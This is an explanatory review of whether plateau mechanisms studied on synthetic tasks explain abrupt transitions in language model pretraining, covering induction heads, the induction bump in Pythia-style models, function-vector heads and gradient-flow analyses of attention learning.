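# Do plateau mechanisms from synthetic tasks explain abrupt transitions in language model pretraining?

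## What would it mean for a synthetic task to explain a transition in pretraining?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its average error falls fairly smoothly, but sometimes the error curve bends, or a new behaviour or internal structure appears, within a small fraction of the run. Researchers have studied such abrupt transitions mostly in much smaller networks trained on artificial tasks, where the error can stay flat for a long time and then drop sharply. For some of these tasks, they have worked out in detail why this happens. We don't yet know how far these explanations apply to models trained on natural text, and finding out requires some agreement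 on what would count as an explanation.

### How pretraining works

*Large Language Models*, a chapter of the textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, gives the example of a model predicting the word after "So long and thanks for". The model has a toy vocabulary of four words and gives them probabilities of 0.44 ("all"), 0.33 ("the"), 0.15 ("your") and 0.08 ("that"). The cross-entropy loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. The text continues with "all", so the loss here is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it had continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 at every position.

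In each training step, the software averages the loss over all positions in a batch of text sequences and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The batch size is the number of sequences in the batch, and the context length is the number of tokens in each sequence, which limits how far back the model can look when predicting a token.

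In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of open models that researchers often use to study training. Each step used a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and training ran for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Step 1,000 of a Pythia run therefore comes at 2.1 billion tokens. The same step comes at a different token count in a family with another batch size, so anyone who claims that two models change "at the same point" has to state whether they are counting steps or tokens.

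Researchers look back at a training run through checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters. Each Pythia run has 154: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps. A gradual change that starts at step 1,200 and takes 300 steps falls entirely between two checkpoints, so it will look instantaneous.

The random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, can also affect a training run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine more models with new seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs, including the originals, stood out, both 410-million-parameter models with sudden spikes in the loss. Someone who studied only one of those two runs might have mistaken the spikes for a normal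 stage of learning.

The network inside nearly all of these models is a transformer, a stack of layers that keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. The vectors that the layers compute are the model's hidden states. In every layer a feedforward part processes each position separately, while attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, a single attention head turns the vector at each position into three others: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

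$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the table of weights $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention map. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a useful map for the last word puts large weights on "chicken" and "road", either of which "it" could refer to. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters has six layers of eight heads, so it produces 48 maps for every sequence, while the 12-billion-parameter model produces 1,440.

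The matrices that produce queries and keys start out random, and training shapes them. Some attention heads become induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. These heads form during a short stretch early in pretraining called the induction bump.

### Why researchers use small models and artificial tasks

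In natural text a great many skills improve at once, and no one knows what loss a perfect predictor would reach. A synthetic task removes both difficulties. It is an artificial data source with known rules, usually one that exercises a single skill. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Tasklets*, collected sixteen of them, among them copying, counting and the tracking of a running sum. Their simplest recall task presents pairs of a key and a value, then a separator, then a key to look up. With three pairs a sequence could read:

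`4 7 3 8 2 6 | 4`

The correct next token is 7, because key 4 was paired with value 7 earlier in the sequence. In another sequence, key 4 may be paired with value 1, so a model cannot solve the task by storing the answer in its parameters. It has to retrieve the value from the current sequence, which is what an induction head does.

Small networks on such data take little compute to train repeatedly and are easy to analyze. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, also valued knowing the best solution in advance. One of their tasks asks for sums of neighbouring numbers, modulo 17, so the inputs 5, 9, 14 call for the outputs 5, 14, 6. The last output depends only on the 9 and the 14, so the ideal attention map puts all its weight on them for that output. Gopalani and Hu could therefore compute the share of attention on the right positions at every training step.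 In their runs, that share rose well before the loss fell.

A synthetic task can leave out whatever makes the natural one hard, as research on recall has shown. Predicting natural text also requires recall. For example, after "Hakuna Matata! It means no worries", a model that sees "Hakuna Matata means no" should predict "worries". In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) compared transformers with gated-convolution models, which mix positions through fixed filters instead of attention. Earlier work had shown that gated convolutions solve synthetic recall perfectly, but they still lagged behind transformers on natural text. Tokens that required recall made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average. The older synthetic task had used one query per sequence, always at the same place, with a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. When Arora and colleagues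 allowed several queries at varying places and a large vocabulary, the weakness appeared in the synthetic task too. Their result concerns what an architecture can do, not how fast it learns, but a synthetic task used to study plateaus can omit the source of difficulty in the same way.

### Three meanings of "emergence"

The literature uses the word "emergence" loosely. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) found it applied both to surprising jumps in benchmark accuracy as scale grows and to any ability a model wasn't explicitly trained for. For studying plateaus, it is more useful to classify transitions by what the horizontal axis of the graph measures.

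If the axis counts the steps of one training run, a sudden change is an abrupt transition in the sense above, and the same network performs better after it than before. On synthetic tasks, the transition often follows a loss plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss barely falls even though it later falls much further.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, instead called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Each point on their graphs is a separate model, typically at the end of its training. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until the 13-billion-parameter version, where performance jumped. Such a graph does not show whether the successful model acquired arithmetic suddenly or gradually. It also does not cleanly separate model size from training time because, as Zucchet,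 D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The emergence of sparse attention*, the usual axis is total computation, roughly model size multiplied by the number of training steps.

Finally, grokking is late generalisation on a fixed dataset, where a network memorises the training examples first and learns the rule much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but held-out accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

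Grokking needs a fixed set of examples to memorise. Gopalani and Hu stress that their plateaus arise without one, since they drew fresh sequences at every step, and their training and test losses were nearly identical. Early pretraining is much closer to their setting. The standard Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens from a 334-billion-token corpus, so no text was repeated except for duplicates in the corpus. Grokking may still matter later in training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Li and colleagues, who report it in large-scale pretraining, often well after the training loss has converged. The induction bump, however, occurs within roughly the first one per cent of a Pythia run, when the loss is still far from converging.

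### Four tests of an explanation

Suppose a theory explains the plateau in key-value recall. Extending it to a transition in pretraining means claiming that both have the same cause. Four tests bear on that claim: signs, intervention, timing and forecast.

The signs test is whether the language model shows the same outward symptoms. During the plateau on their synthetic tasks, Gopalani and Hu saw outputs that repeated a few tokens and hidden states that were nearly parallel across positions. They then found both in early checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo-2, another open model. We would have reason to doubt a theory whose symptoms never appeared in real models, but passing this test is weak evidence by itself, because a curve that stays flat and then drops is very easy to produce.

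A plateau followed by an abrupt rise is easy to produce. If a useful quantity starts at a millionth of its final value and grows in proportion to its own size until it levels off (logistic growth), with the growth rate set to one, it takes 11.6 units of time to reach a tenth of its final value and only 4.4 more to reach nine tenths. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about attention or language. Any feedback in which partial learning speeds up further learning will give a similar curve, and Zucchet and colleagues note that simpler networks without attention also improve abruptly. Theorists have proposed many causes, including a start near a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although some direction still leads downhill, and a symmetry between neurons that training has to break. For grokking alone, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists explanations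 based on representation learning, the size of the weights, a switch between two training regimes, and two phases of implicit bias.

The way a benchmark is scored can also produce a jump. If a ten-token answer gets credit only when every token is right, and errors are independent, then raising per-token accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent raises the score from 0.1 to 35 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a new mechanism and a thresholded score can both contribute to the same jump, and that plotting accuracy against scale will not distinguish their effects.

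Intervention is stronger evidence because it changes the supposed cause and leaves the rest alone. Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start of training, and their small model converged sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau grew longer. They also gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings of a trained one, and the plateau almost disappeared, but it remained when they transferred the trained feedforward part instead. This contrast points to attention rather than a general benefit of starting with some good parameters. The corresponding test in pretraining is whether the same change also removes or shortens a plateau. This is harder to test because nobody can write down the ideal attention map for natural text, so experimenters have to target a pattern whose role they already understand.

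For the timing test the evidence is a relation between settings and delay. In a recall task with $N_{\text{pairs}}$ pairs and a vocabulary of $N_{\text{tokens}}$ tokens, Zucchet and colleagues fitted the length of the plateau, in training steps, as

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

Doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it almost five times as long. If the same mechanism determines when a transition happens in pretraining, comparable changes to the text or the training settings should shift the transition in the same direction. The scaling exponents need not match, since Zucchet and colleagues found that on another synthetic task they changed with the optimizer, the architecture and the details of the task.

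The forecast test is of most practical interest. It checks whether an account can be used to predict the onset of a transition before the run reaches it. This requires a criterion for onset, which is partly a matter of convention. Zucchet and colleagues use the moment when accuracy reaches 5 per cent, a choice they call arbitrary. They also observe that researchers can usually construct a measure of hidden progress only after the ability has appeared. The attention share that Gopalani and Hu tracked has this limitation. It rises during the plateau, as a warning signal should, but computing it requires a list of the correct positions, which doesn't exist for an ability that no model has yet shown.

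Correctly predicting when a transition will happen is evidence for a proposed mechanism only if a change in training settings has shifted the timing and the mechanism still predicts it. Induction heads form at around 2.5 billion tokens in models of quite different sizes, so someone with no theory could predict the same figure for the next model and probably come close.

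## What happens in a language model during the induction bump?

The figure of 2.5 billion tokens comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss curve bends early in training, when induction heads form. As far as they knew, nobody had previously traced a sudden change in a network's training to a particular circuit. The induction bump is a good test case for explanations from synthetic tasks because we know what forms and roughly when.

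### The two-layer circuit

Take the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. B followed A the first time, so a model with an induction head gives B a high probability as the next token. This takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At the second position, where the token is B, it adds to the hidden state a record that the preceding token was A.
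2. In the later layer, the induction head computes a query at the fourth position that represents the current token, A. Its key at the second position represents the preceding token, which was also A. Query and key match, so most of the attention goes to the second position.
3. The value at the second position represents the token there, B. The head's output raises the logit of B, which is the score that the softmax turns into a probability.

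One ordinary attention layer can't do this because its key at B's position would depend only on B, not on the A before it. The later head has to compute its keys from the earlier head's output, which is called K-composition. The resulting rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occur together in the training data.

Real heads follow this scheme closely but not perfectly. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test on two-layer models without feedforward parts. The Redwood team replaced a head's attention with a hand-written pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Attending only to the previous token preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token preserved about 65 per cent, and matching on two tokens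 instead of one added another 10 percentage points. The hand-written patterns therefore missed about a quarter of the induction head's contribution.

### Two ways to measure it

The prefix-matching score measures the attention in step 2. It uses a sequence of $n$ random tokens followed by an exact copy, so that ordinary word statistics are no help. For each token in the copy, it takes the attention that head $h$ pays to the token that came next the first time:

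$$\mathrm{PM}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha^{(h)}_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

In the sequence A B C A B C, the first term of the score is the attention from position 4 to position 2. A perfect head scores 1. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses 50 random tokens, while Olsson and colleagues used 25 and repeated them four times. Under the original definition, an induction head must also copy, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to.

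The in-context learning score describes the whole model's behaviour. It is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th:

$$\mathrm{ICL} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

A model that gained nothing from the 450 extra tokens would score zero. A score of −0.4 means that the model gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The score's name can mislead, because "in-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

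### What the original study found

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models. Twelve were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had feedforward parts. Another twelve had the same designs but were trained on a different dataset, made up of internet books. Six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the remaining four were part of an experiment on the architecture.

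In models with more than one layer, the magnitude of the in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when computed with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 within a short window, then hardly changed for the rest of training. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window. Oddly, the largest model ended with about the same in-context learning score as a two-layer one. It still predicted text much better, but most of its advantage came within the first ten tokens of the context, and both models gained a similar amount from the tokens after that.

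Olsson and colleagues also saw the change in individual words when they compared the models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the bump. The models got better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a repeated name. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

During the induction bump, the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. The loss is already falling when the bump begins, unlike during the long plateaus on synthetic tasks. This is because a language model can improve at other skills before it forms induction heads, while a network with only one skill to learn has nothing else to improve. An explanation borrowed from synthetic tasks therefore has to account for the delay in forming induction heads while the total loss keeps falling.

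Later papers disagree on when the original study placed the bump, and the study itself gives two ranges. Its main text puts the bump between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but its technical details give about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. The full-scale models' checkpoints are too far apart to show which range is right, because the researchers saved one only each time the number of steps doubled. For most of these models, one checkpoint is at 2.1 billion tokens and the next is at 4.3 billion.

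In the small models, the learning rate was also rising until 1.5 billion tokens, so the increase overlapped with the lower range. The rising learning rate alone can't have produced the bump, since one-layer models trained on the same schedule had no bump.

### Evidence that the circuit causes the change

The one-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little from long contexts. This is what the circuit predicts, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that one layer could do the job. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position $j$ with the key at the position before:

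$$k_j' = \sigma(a)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(a)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $a$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A, the key for B can now contain information about the first A without an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change went through the transition, and two-layer models with it did so earlier than ordinary two-layer models.

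The smeared-key experiment is the part of the original study most similar to the interventions on synthetic tasks. Gopalani and Hu shortened a plateau by giving a network attention weights from a trained one. The smeared key gives a language model one part of the attention circuit, and the rest then forms sooner. However, the evidence comes only from one- and two-layer models, each trained once.

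The second kind of causal evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling a head in a trained model and measuring what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times across the heads and checkpoints of their small models. In the models without feedforward layers, almost all of the in-context learning score depended on induction heads. Results from models with feedforward layers are harder to interpret, because disabling a head can also disrupt later computations that use its output.

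*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, explains why the two experiments complement each other. Ablation shows that a model needs a head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation produced the ability. The smeared key changes when the circuit can form, and the time at which the ability appears shifts with it.

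Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size. Their evidence for these models is mostly that induction heads appear at the same time as the score improves, in runs with only 14 or 15 checkpoints. They also describe a plausible alternative, that the bump might be when a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together, and induction heads might be only one result. A large model has many more heads to combine, so other circuits could account for much of its improvement.

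### The stages of a small model

Saving many checkpoints of a small model makes it possible to see what comes before the bump. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no feedforward parts on natural text. They divided the run without deciding in advance which abilities to look for. Instead, they estimated the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which describes the shape of the loss around the current parameters. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then, apart from a logarithmic factor,

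$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0.$$

A low value of this estimate means that many small changes to the parameters leave the loss nearly unchanged, which may indicate a simpler model. Hoogland and colleagues placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate's curve levelled off, then examined what changed inside the model during each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What forms |
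|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Use of word position; common sequences of three and four tokens; first links between the heads of the later circuit |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads; a large change in the in-context learning score |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

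By the end of LM1, the model's predictions were close to bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another in the corpus. Bigram statistics are a partial solution, meaning a simple rule that gets part of the task right and that a network learns before the full solution. Networks trained on synthetic tasks often learn in the same order. The partial solution to natural text contains a lot to learn, though, and the model kept extending it to longer phrases throughout LM2.

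LM3 is harder to reconcile with existing theory because the local learning coefficient fell during this stage. By this measure, the model became simpler while its previous-token heads formed. In the best-understood theory of training that moves from one saddle point to the next, networks learn increasingly complex approximations of their data. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this theory does not account for a stage of simplification. They found that training divided into similar stages with new random seeds, but they don't claim that the same stages occur in every transformer.

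### How abrupt is the bump?

Whether the bump counts as abrupt depends partly on how long the researchers trained the model. A window of 2.5 billion tokens is less than 1 per cent of a 300-billion-token Pythia run. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models for only about 10 billion tokens, so a window from 1 to 3 billion tokens would take up a fifth of the run. Stage LM4 takes up 17 per cent of the run in which Hoogland and colleagues found it.

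The token count doubles during the window, from 2.5 to 5 billion, and the step count doubles during the stage from step 8,500 to step 17,000. A doubling looks sudden on a logarithmic time axis, which is used for the full-scale models, but it includes a great many parameter updates.

Some parts of the circuit also change more gradually than the scores do. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 3-million-parameter model in *Embryology of a Language Model*. Its prefix-matching and in-context learning scores changed mostly during LM4, but K-composition between the previous-token heads and the induction heads had been growing since about step 2,000, and its growth sped up around step 8,500.

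Wang and colleagues also measured susceptibility, which shows, for a given head and token, how changes to the head's weights that alter the model's overall loss also alter its loss on that token. They averaged it over the cases an induction head helps with, where an uncommon pair of tokens appears a second time in a text. The averages stayed small until around step 2,000, rose slowly for thousands of steps, and began to rise rapidly sometime before step 10,000. Two quite different measures therefore indicate that the circuit was developing long before the model's behaviour changed much.

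In controlled experiments, a model's behaviour could change sharply without a sharp change in any one head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, 2024) asked why models have several induction heads and why these seem to appear all at once. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, many heads acquired the behaviour gradually, and their contributions largely added up to produce the sharp transition.

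This resembles the synthetic tasks, where attention on the correct positions also rose before the loss fell. The word "sudden" also needs care, because the in-context learning score changes quickly but the K-composition behind it builds up over a period several times as long as the 900 steps the model needed to learn bigrams.

### What public checkpoints show

Few public models have checkpoints early enough to study the bump. Aoyama and colleagues note that OLMo has checkpoints every 1,000 steps, and that it had already been trained on 4 billion tokens by the first one. The bump was probably over by then. Pythia was the only suitable model family they found.

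*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) follows seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through eight checkpoints each. In all seven, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. This agreement is striking for models that differ a hundredfold in size, but the timing is imprecise because the neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are at 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

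Aoyama and colleagues tracked the change more closely by training their own models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, with 30 checkpoints in the first billion tokens. They fitted straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the onset. Across these models and Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters, they found no significant effect of model size on the onset. Batch size and context length were enough to predict it.

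The often-quoted figure of 2.5 billion tokens therefore reflects how particular models were trained. With smaller batches and shorter contexts, induction heads can form after far fewer tokens. Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Aoyama and Wilcox that found that they began forming after 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

In pretraining, the delay doesn't grow or shrink strongly as networks get larger, so any theory of the plateau that predicts such a change has to explain why it doesn't occur.

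### Do induction heads carry few-shot learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too, by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. They found suggestive examples in their 13-billion-parameter model. One head met the definition of an induction head on random tokens. When a passage was given in English, French and German, it also attended to the words in the earlier versions that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another head helped to sort word pairs such as "month, animal" and "colour, fruit" into numbered categories. On these problems, about 65 per cent of its attention went to earlier examples from the correct category. These examples don't show how much of a model's few-shot learning depends on induction heads.

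*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation. When a prompt gives "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and then asks for the partner of "early", certain attention heads produce a vector that represents the task, here finding the opposite. Adding this function vector to the model's hidden states can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

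To find the heads responsible, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output $\bar h$ on intact prompts. The head's function-vector score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$, where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt:

$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; h \leftarrow \bar h) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

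Todd and colleagues found that in GPT-J, an open model, some, but not all, of the most influential function-vector heads were also induction heads. An experiment that disables induction heads may therefore disable function-vector heads as well.

Yin and Steinhardt distinguished induction heads from function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score and a function-vector score, and treated the top 2 per cent of a model's heads on each score as heads of that kind. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The two scores were still correlated, so when the researchers disabled heads of one kind, they left the top heads of the other kind active.

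On 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy considerably, and this drop exceeded the drop from disabling induction heads by more in larger models.

The order was reversed on the score that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for this score than function-vector heads, though their advantage shrank as models grew. Much of the dispute therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt suggest keeping that term for few-shot tasks and calling the older measure the token-loss difference.

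One disagreement remains even for the older measure. In their smallest models, neither kind of head affected the token-loss difference more than random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads accounted for almost all of it in small models. Architecture may explain some of this, since the clearest results of Olsson and colleagues came from models without feedforward layers. Sparing the top heads of the other kind could also matter, because the top 2 per cent of heads in a 48-head model is a single head, which might serve both functions.

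In the Pythia models, function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy, however, began to improve at about the same time as induction heads formed. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector head turn into an induction head.

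Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be a stepping stone to the more capable function-vector heads. This would explain why disabling induction heads in a finished model reduces few-shot accuracy only slightly, even if they mattered earlier in training. It doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. A direct test, which they leave to future work, would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

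The bump is therefore less important for few-shot learning than the original study proposed. Models' use of repeated text does improve fairly rapidly during the bump, and few-shot learning may start then. But in larger models, few-shot accuracy kept rising for more than 100,000 steps afterward and came to depend mainly on heads that strengthened gradually. Fully explaining why induction heads form when they do would still leave most of that growth unexplained.

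## Why does attention learning stall on synthetic tasks?

The most detailed explanation of plateaus involves two sets of weights. One set directs attention to particular tokens, and the other turns the attended tokens into an output. Each set's training signal depends on the other set, and both signals are close to zero at the start of training. The parameters therefore start near a saddle point, which they leave slowly at first and then very fast. If the task is simple enough, researchers can calculate how long this takes.

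### A task with one relevant token

Zucchet and colleagues made this calculation for a task they call single-location linear regression. Each input is a sequence of $L$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The correct output is $W^* x_L$, where $x_L$ is the last token and $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. The other tokens are noise. A network has to learn which token to use and which matrix to apply to it.

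Their simplified attention layer has one learnable score $a_t$ for each position and one learnable matrix $W$:

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathrm{softmax}(a)_t\, x_t$$

The scores here depend only on position, so the attention map is the same for every input. In a real transformer, they depend on the tokens through queries and keys. The scores and the matrix all start at zero, so attention is initially uniform, with a weight of $1/L$ on each token.

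If $L$ is 512, the layer initially averages 512 tokens, only one of which matters. While attention stays uniform, even the ideal matrix $W^*$ would reduce the loss by only 0.2 per cent, so $W$ gets a weak signal and the loss curve looks flat. The attention scores get no signal at first, because while $W$ is zero, the output is zero whatever the scores are, and changing them can't reduce the loss.

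### Two equations for the whole layer

With 64-dimensional tokens and $L = 512$, this layer has 4,608 parameters. Zucchet and colleagues showed that two numbers are enough to describe how they all change. The first, $w$, measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$. It starts at 0 and has to reach $\sqrt{d}$. The second, $\Delta a$, is the score of the last token minus the score of any other. It determines the attention on the last token:

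$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,e^{-\Delta a}}$$

The analysis uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow the two numbers change as follows:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\left[\alpha\,(\sqrt{d} - \alpha w) - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\, w}{L-1}\right]$$

$$\frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,w}{d}\left[\sqrt{d} - \alpha w + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,w}{L-1}\right]$$

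In each pair of square brackets, the last term comes from the noise and the rest comes from the relevant token. The signal for $w$ is multiplied by $\alpha$, which starts at $1/L$. The signal for $\Delta a$ is multiplied by both $\alpha$ and $w$, so it starts at zero. Once $w$ has grown a little, $\Delta a$ begins to grow too. This raises $\alpha$, which makes both $w$ and $\Delta a$ grow faster, and this feedback eventually ends the plateau.

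The two equations also describe less idealised training well. Zucchet and colleagues compared them with ordinary stochastic gradient descent from random starting weights, with batches of 32 sequences and $L = d = 256$. The loss, the attention and $w$ all followed the predicted curves closely.

### How long the plateau lasts

Near the start, when $L$ and $d$ are large, the equations are approximately linear:

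$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}\,L}$$

At the starting point, the loss surface curves downwards in the direction in which $w$ and $\Delta a$ grow together and upwards in another, like a saddle. Both curvatures have size $\lambda$, which is 1/4,096 for $d = 64$ and $L = 512$. The starting point is not quite a saddle point, because the gradient there is $\lambda$ rather than zero.

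The solution is $w = \sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$. At first, $w$ grows in proportion to time and $\Delta a$ in proportion to time squared, so the output matrix grows faster. After 1,000 units of time, $w$ is about 0.25 but $\Delta a$ is only 0.03, and attention on the relevant token has risen from 0.195 per cent to 0.201 per cent.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of the initial loss that has to disappear before the plateau counts as over. Zucchet and colleagues derive the escape time

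$$T_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,L}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon \sqrt{d}\,L\right)$$

For $d = 64$, $L = 512$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, $\sqrt{d}\,L$ is 4,096. The logarithm of 0.8 × 4,096 is about 8.09, and multiplying it by 2,048 gives about 16,600 units of time. Doubling the sequence length gives about 36,000 units, slightly more than double because the logarithm grows too. In gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$, one unit of time corresponds to about $1/\eta$ steps.

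The formula predicts how the plateau's length scales better than it predicts the length itself. The full derivation in the paper's appendix has $2\varepsilon$ inside the logarithm, which raises the first figure to about 18,000. But a power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to simulations of the simplified layer, $1.51\,L^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, gives only about 5,600.

Most of this gap comes from the linear approximation, in which attention grows in proportion to $\Delta a$. The softmax actually makes it grow exponentially. Keeping the exponential and dropping only the terms that are small early on gives

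$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda e^{\Delta a}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \lambda w\, e^{\Delta a}$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $\Delta a = w^2/2$. Both numbers rise sharply at time $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,/\lambda$, or about $1.25\sqrt{d}\,L$. For the example, this is about 5,100 units, close to the simulations. The formula no longer contains a logarithm, which also explains why the fitted exponents are so near 1 and ½.

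In the same approximation, attention on the relevant token rises abruptly even though nothing in the equations changes suddenly. It takes roughly 3,500 units to go from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, another 1,400 to reach 1.4 per cent, and then only about 220 more to reach 15 per cent.

The equations also indicate that learning attention causes more of the delay than learning the matrix $W$. If the layer started with the ideal matrix but uniform attention, the plateau would shrink to about 500 units. With ideal attention and a zero matrix, it would shrink to about 50. Gopalani and Hu's transplant experiment also pointed to attention. But transplanting the feedforward part didn't remove their plateau, whereas the equations predict that a head start on the output side should shorten it considerably. The comparison is loose, because a feedforward part does a different job from $W$.

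### Training the output before the attention

In these equations the output weights move first, but that doesn't show that they have to. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) tests this by training the two sets of weights separately. In the paper's main task, a network with a single attention head decides whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol, which it has to infer from labelled examples. The head starts with uniform attention.

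Taking one gradient step on the attention, followed by any amount of training on the output weights, provably fails for at least one choice of symbol. Training only the attention or only the output weights also fails for at least one choice. Training can reach any desired accuracy if it takes one step on the output weights, then one on the attention, and then continues on the output weights. The single attention step has to be very large, but it works because the output weights already distinguish the target symbol from the others.

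When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both sets of weights together using an alphabet of 50 symbols, the output weights separated first. Attention began to favour the target at step 31 and was almost entirely on it by step 127.

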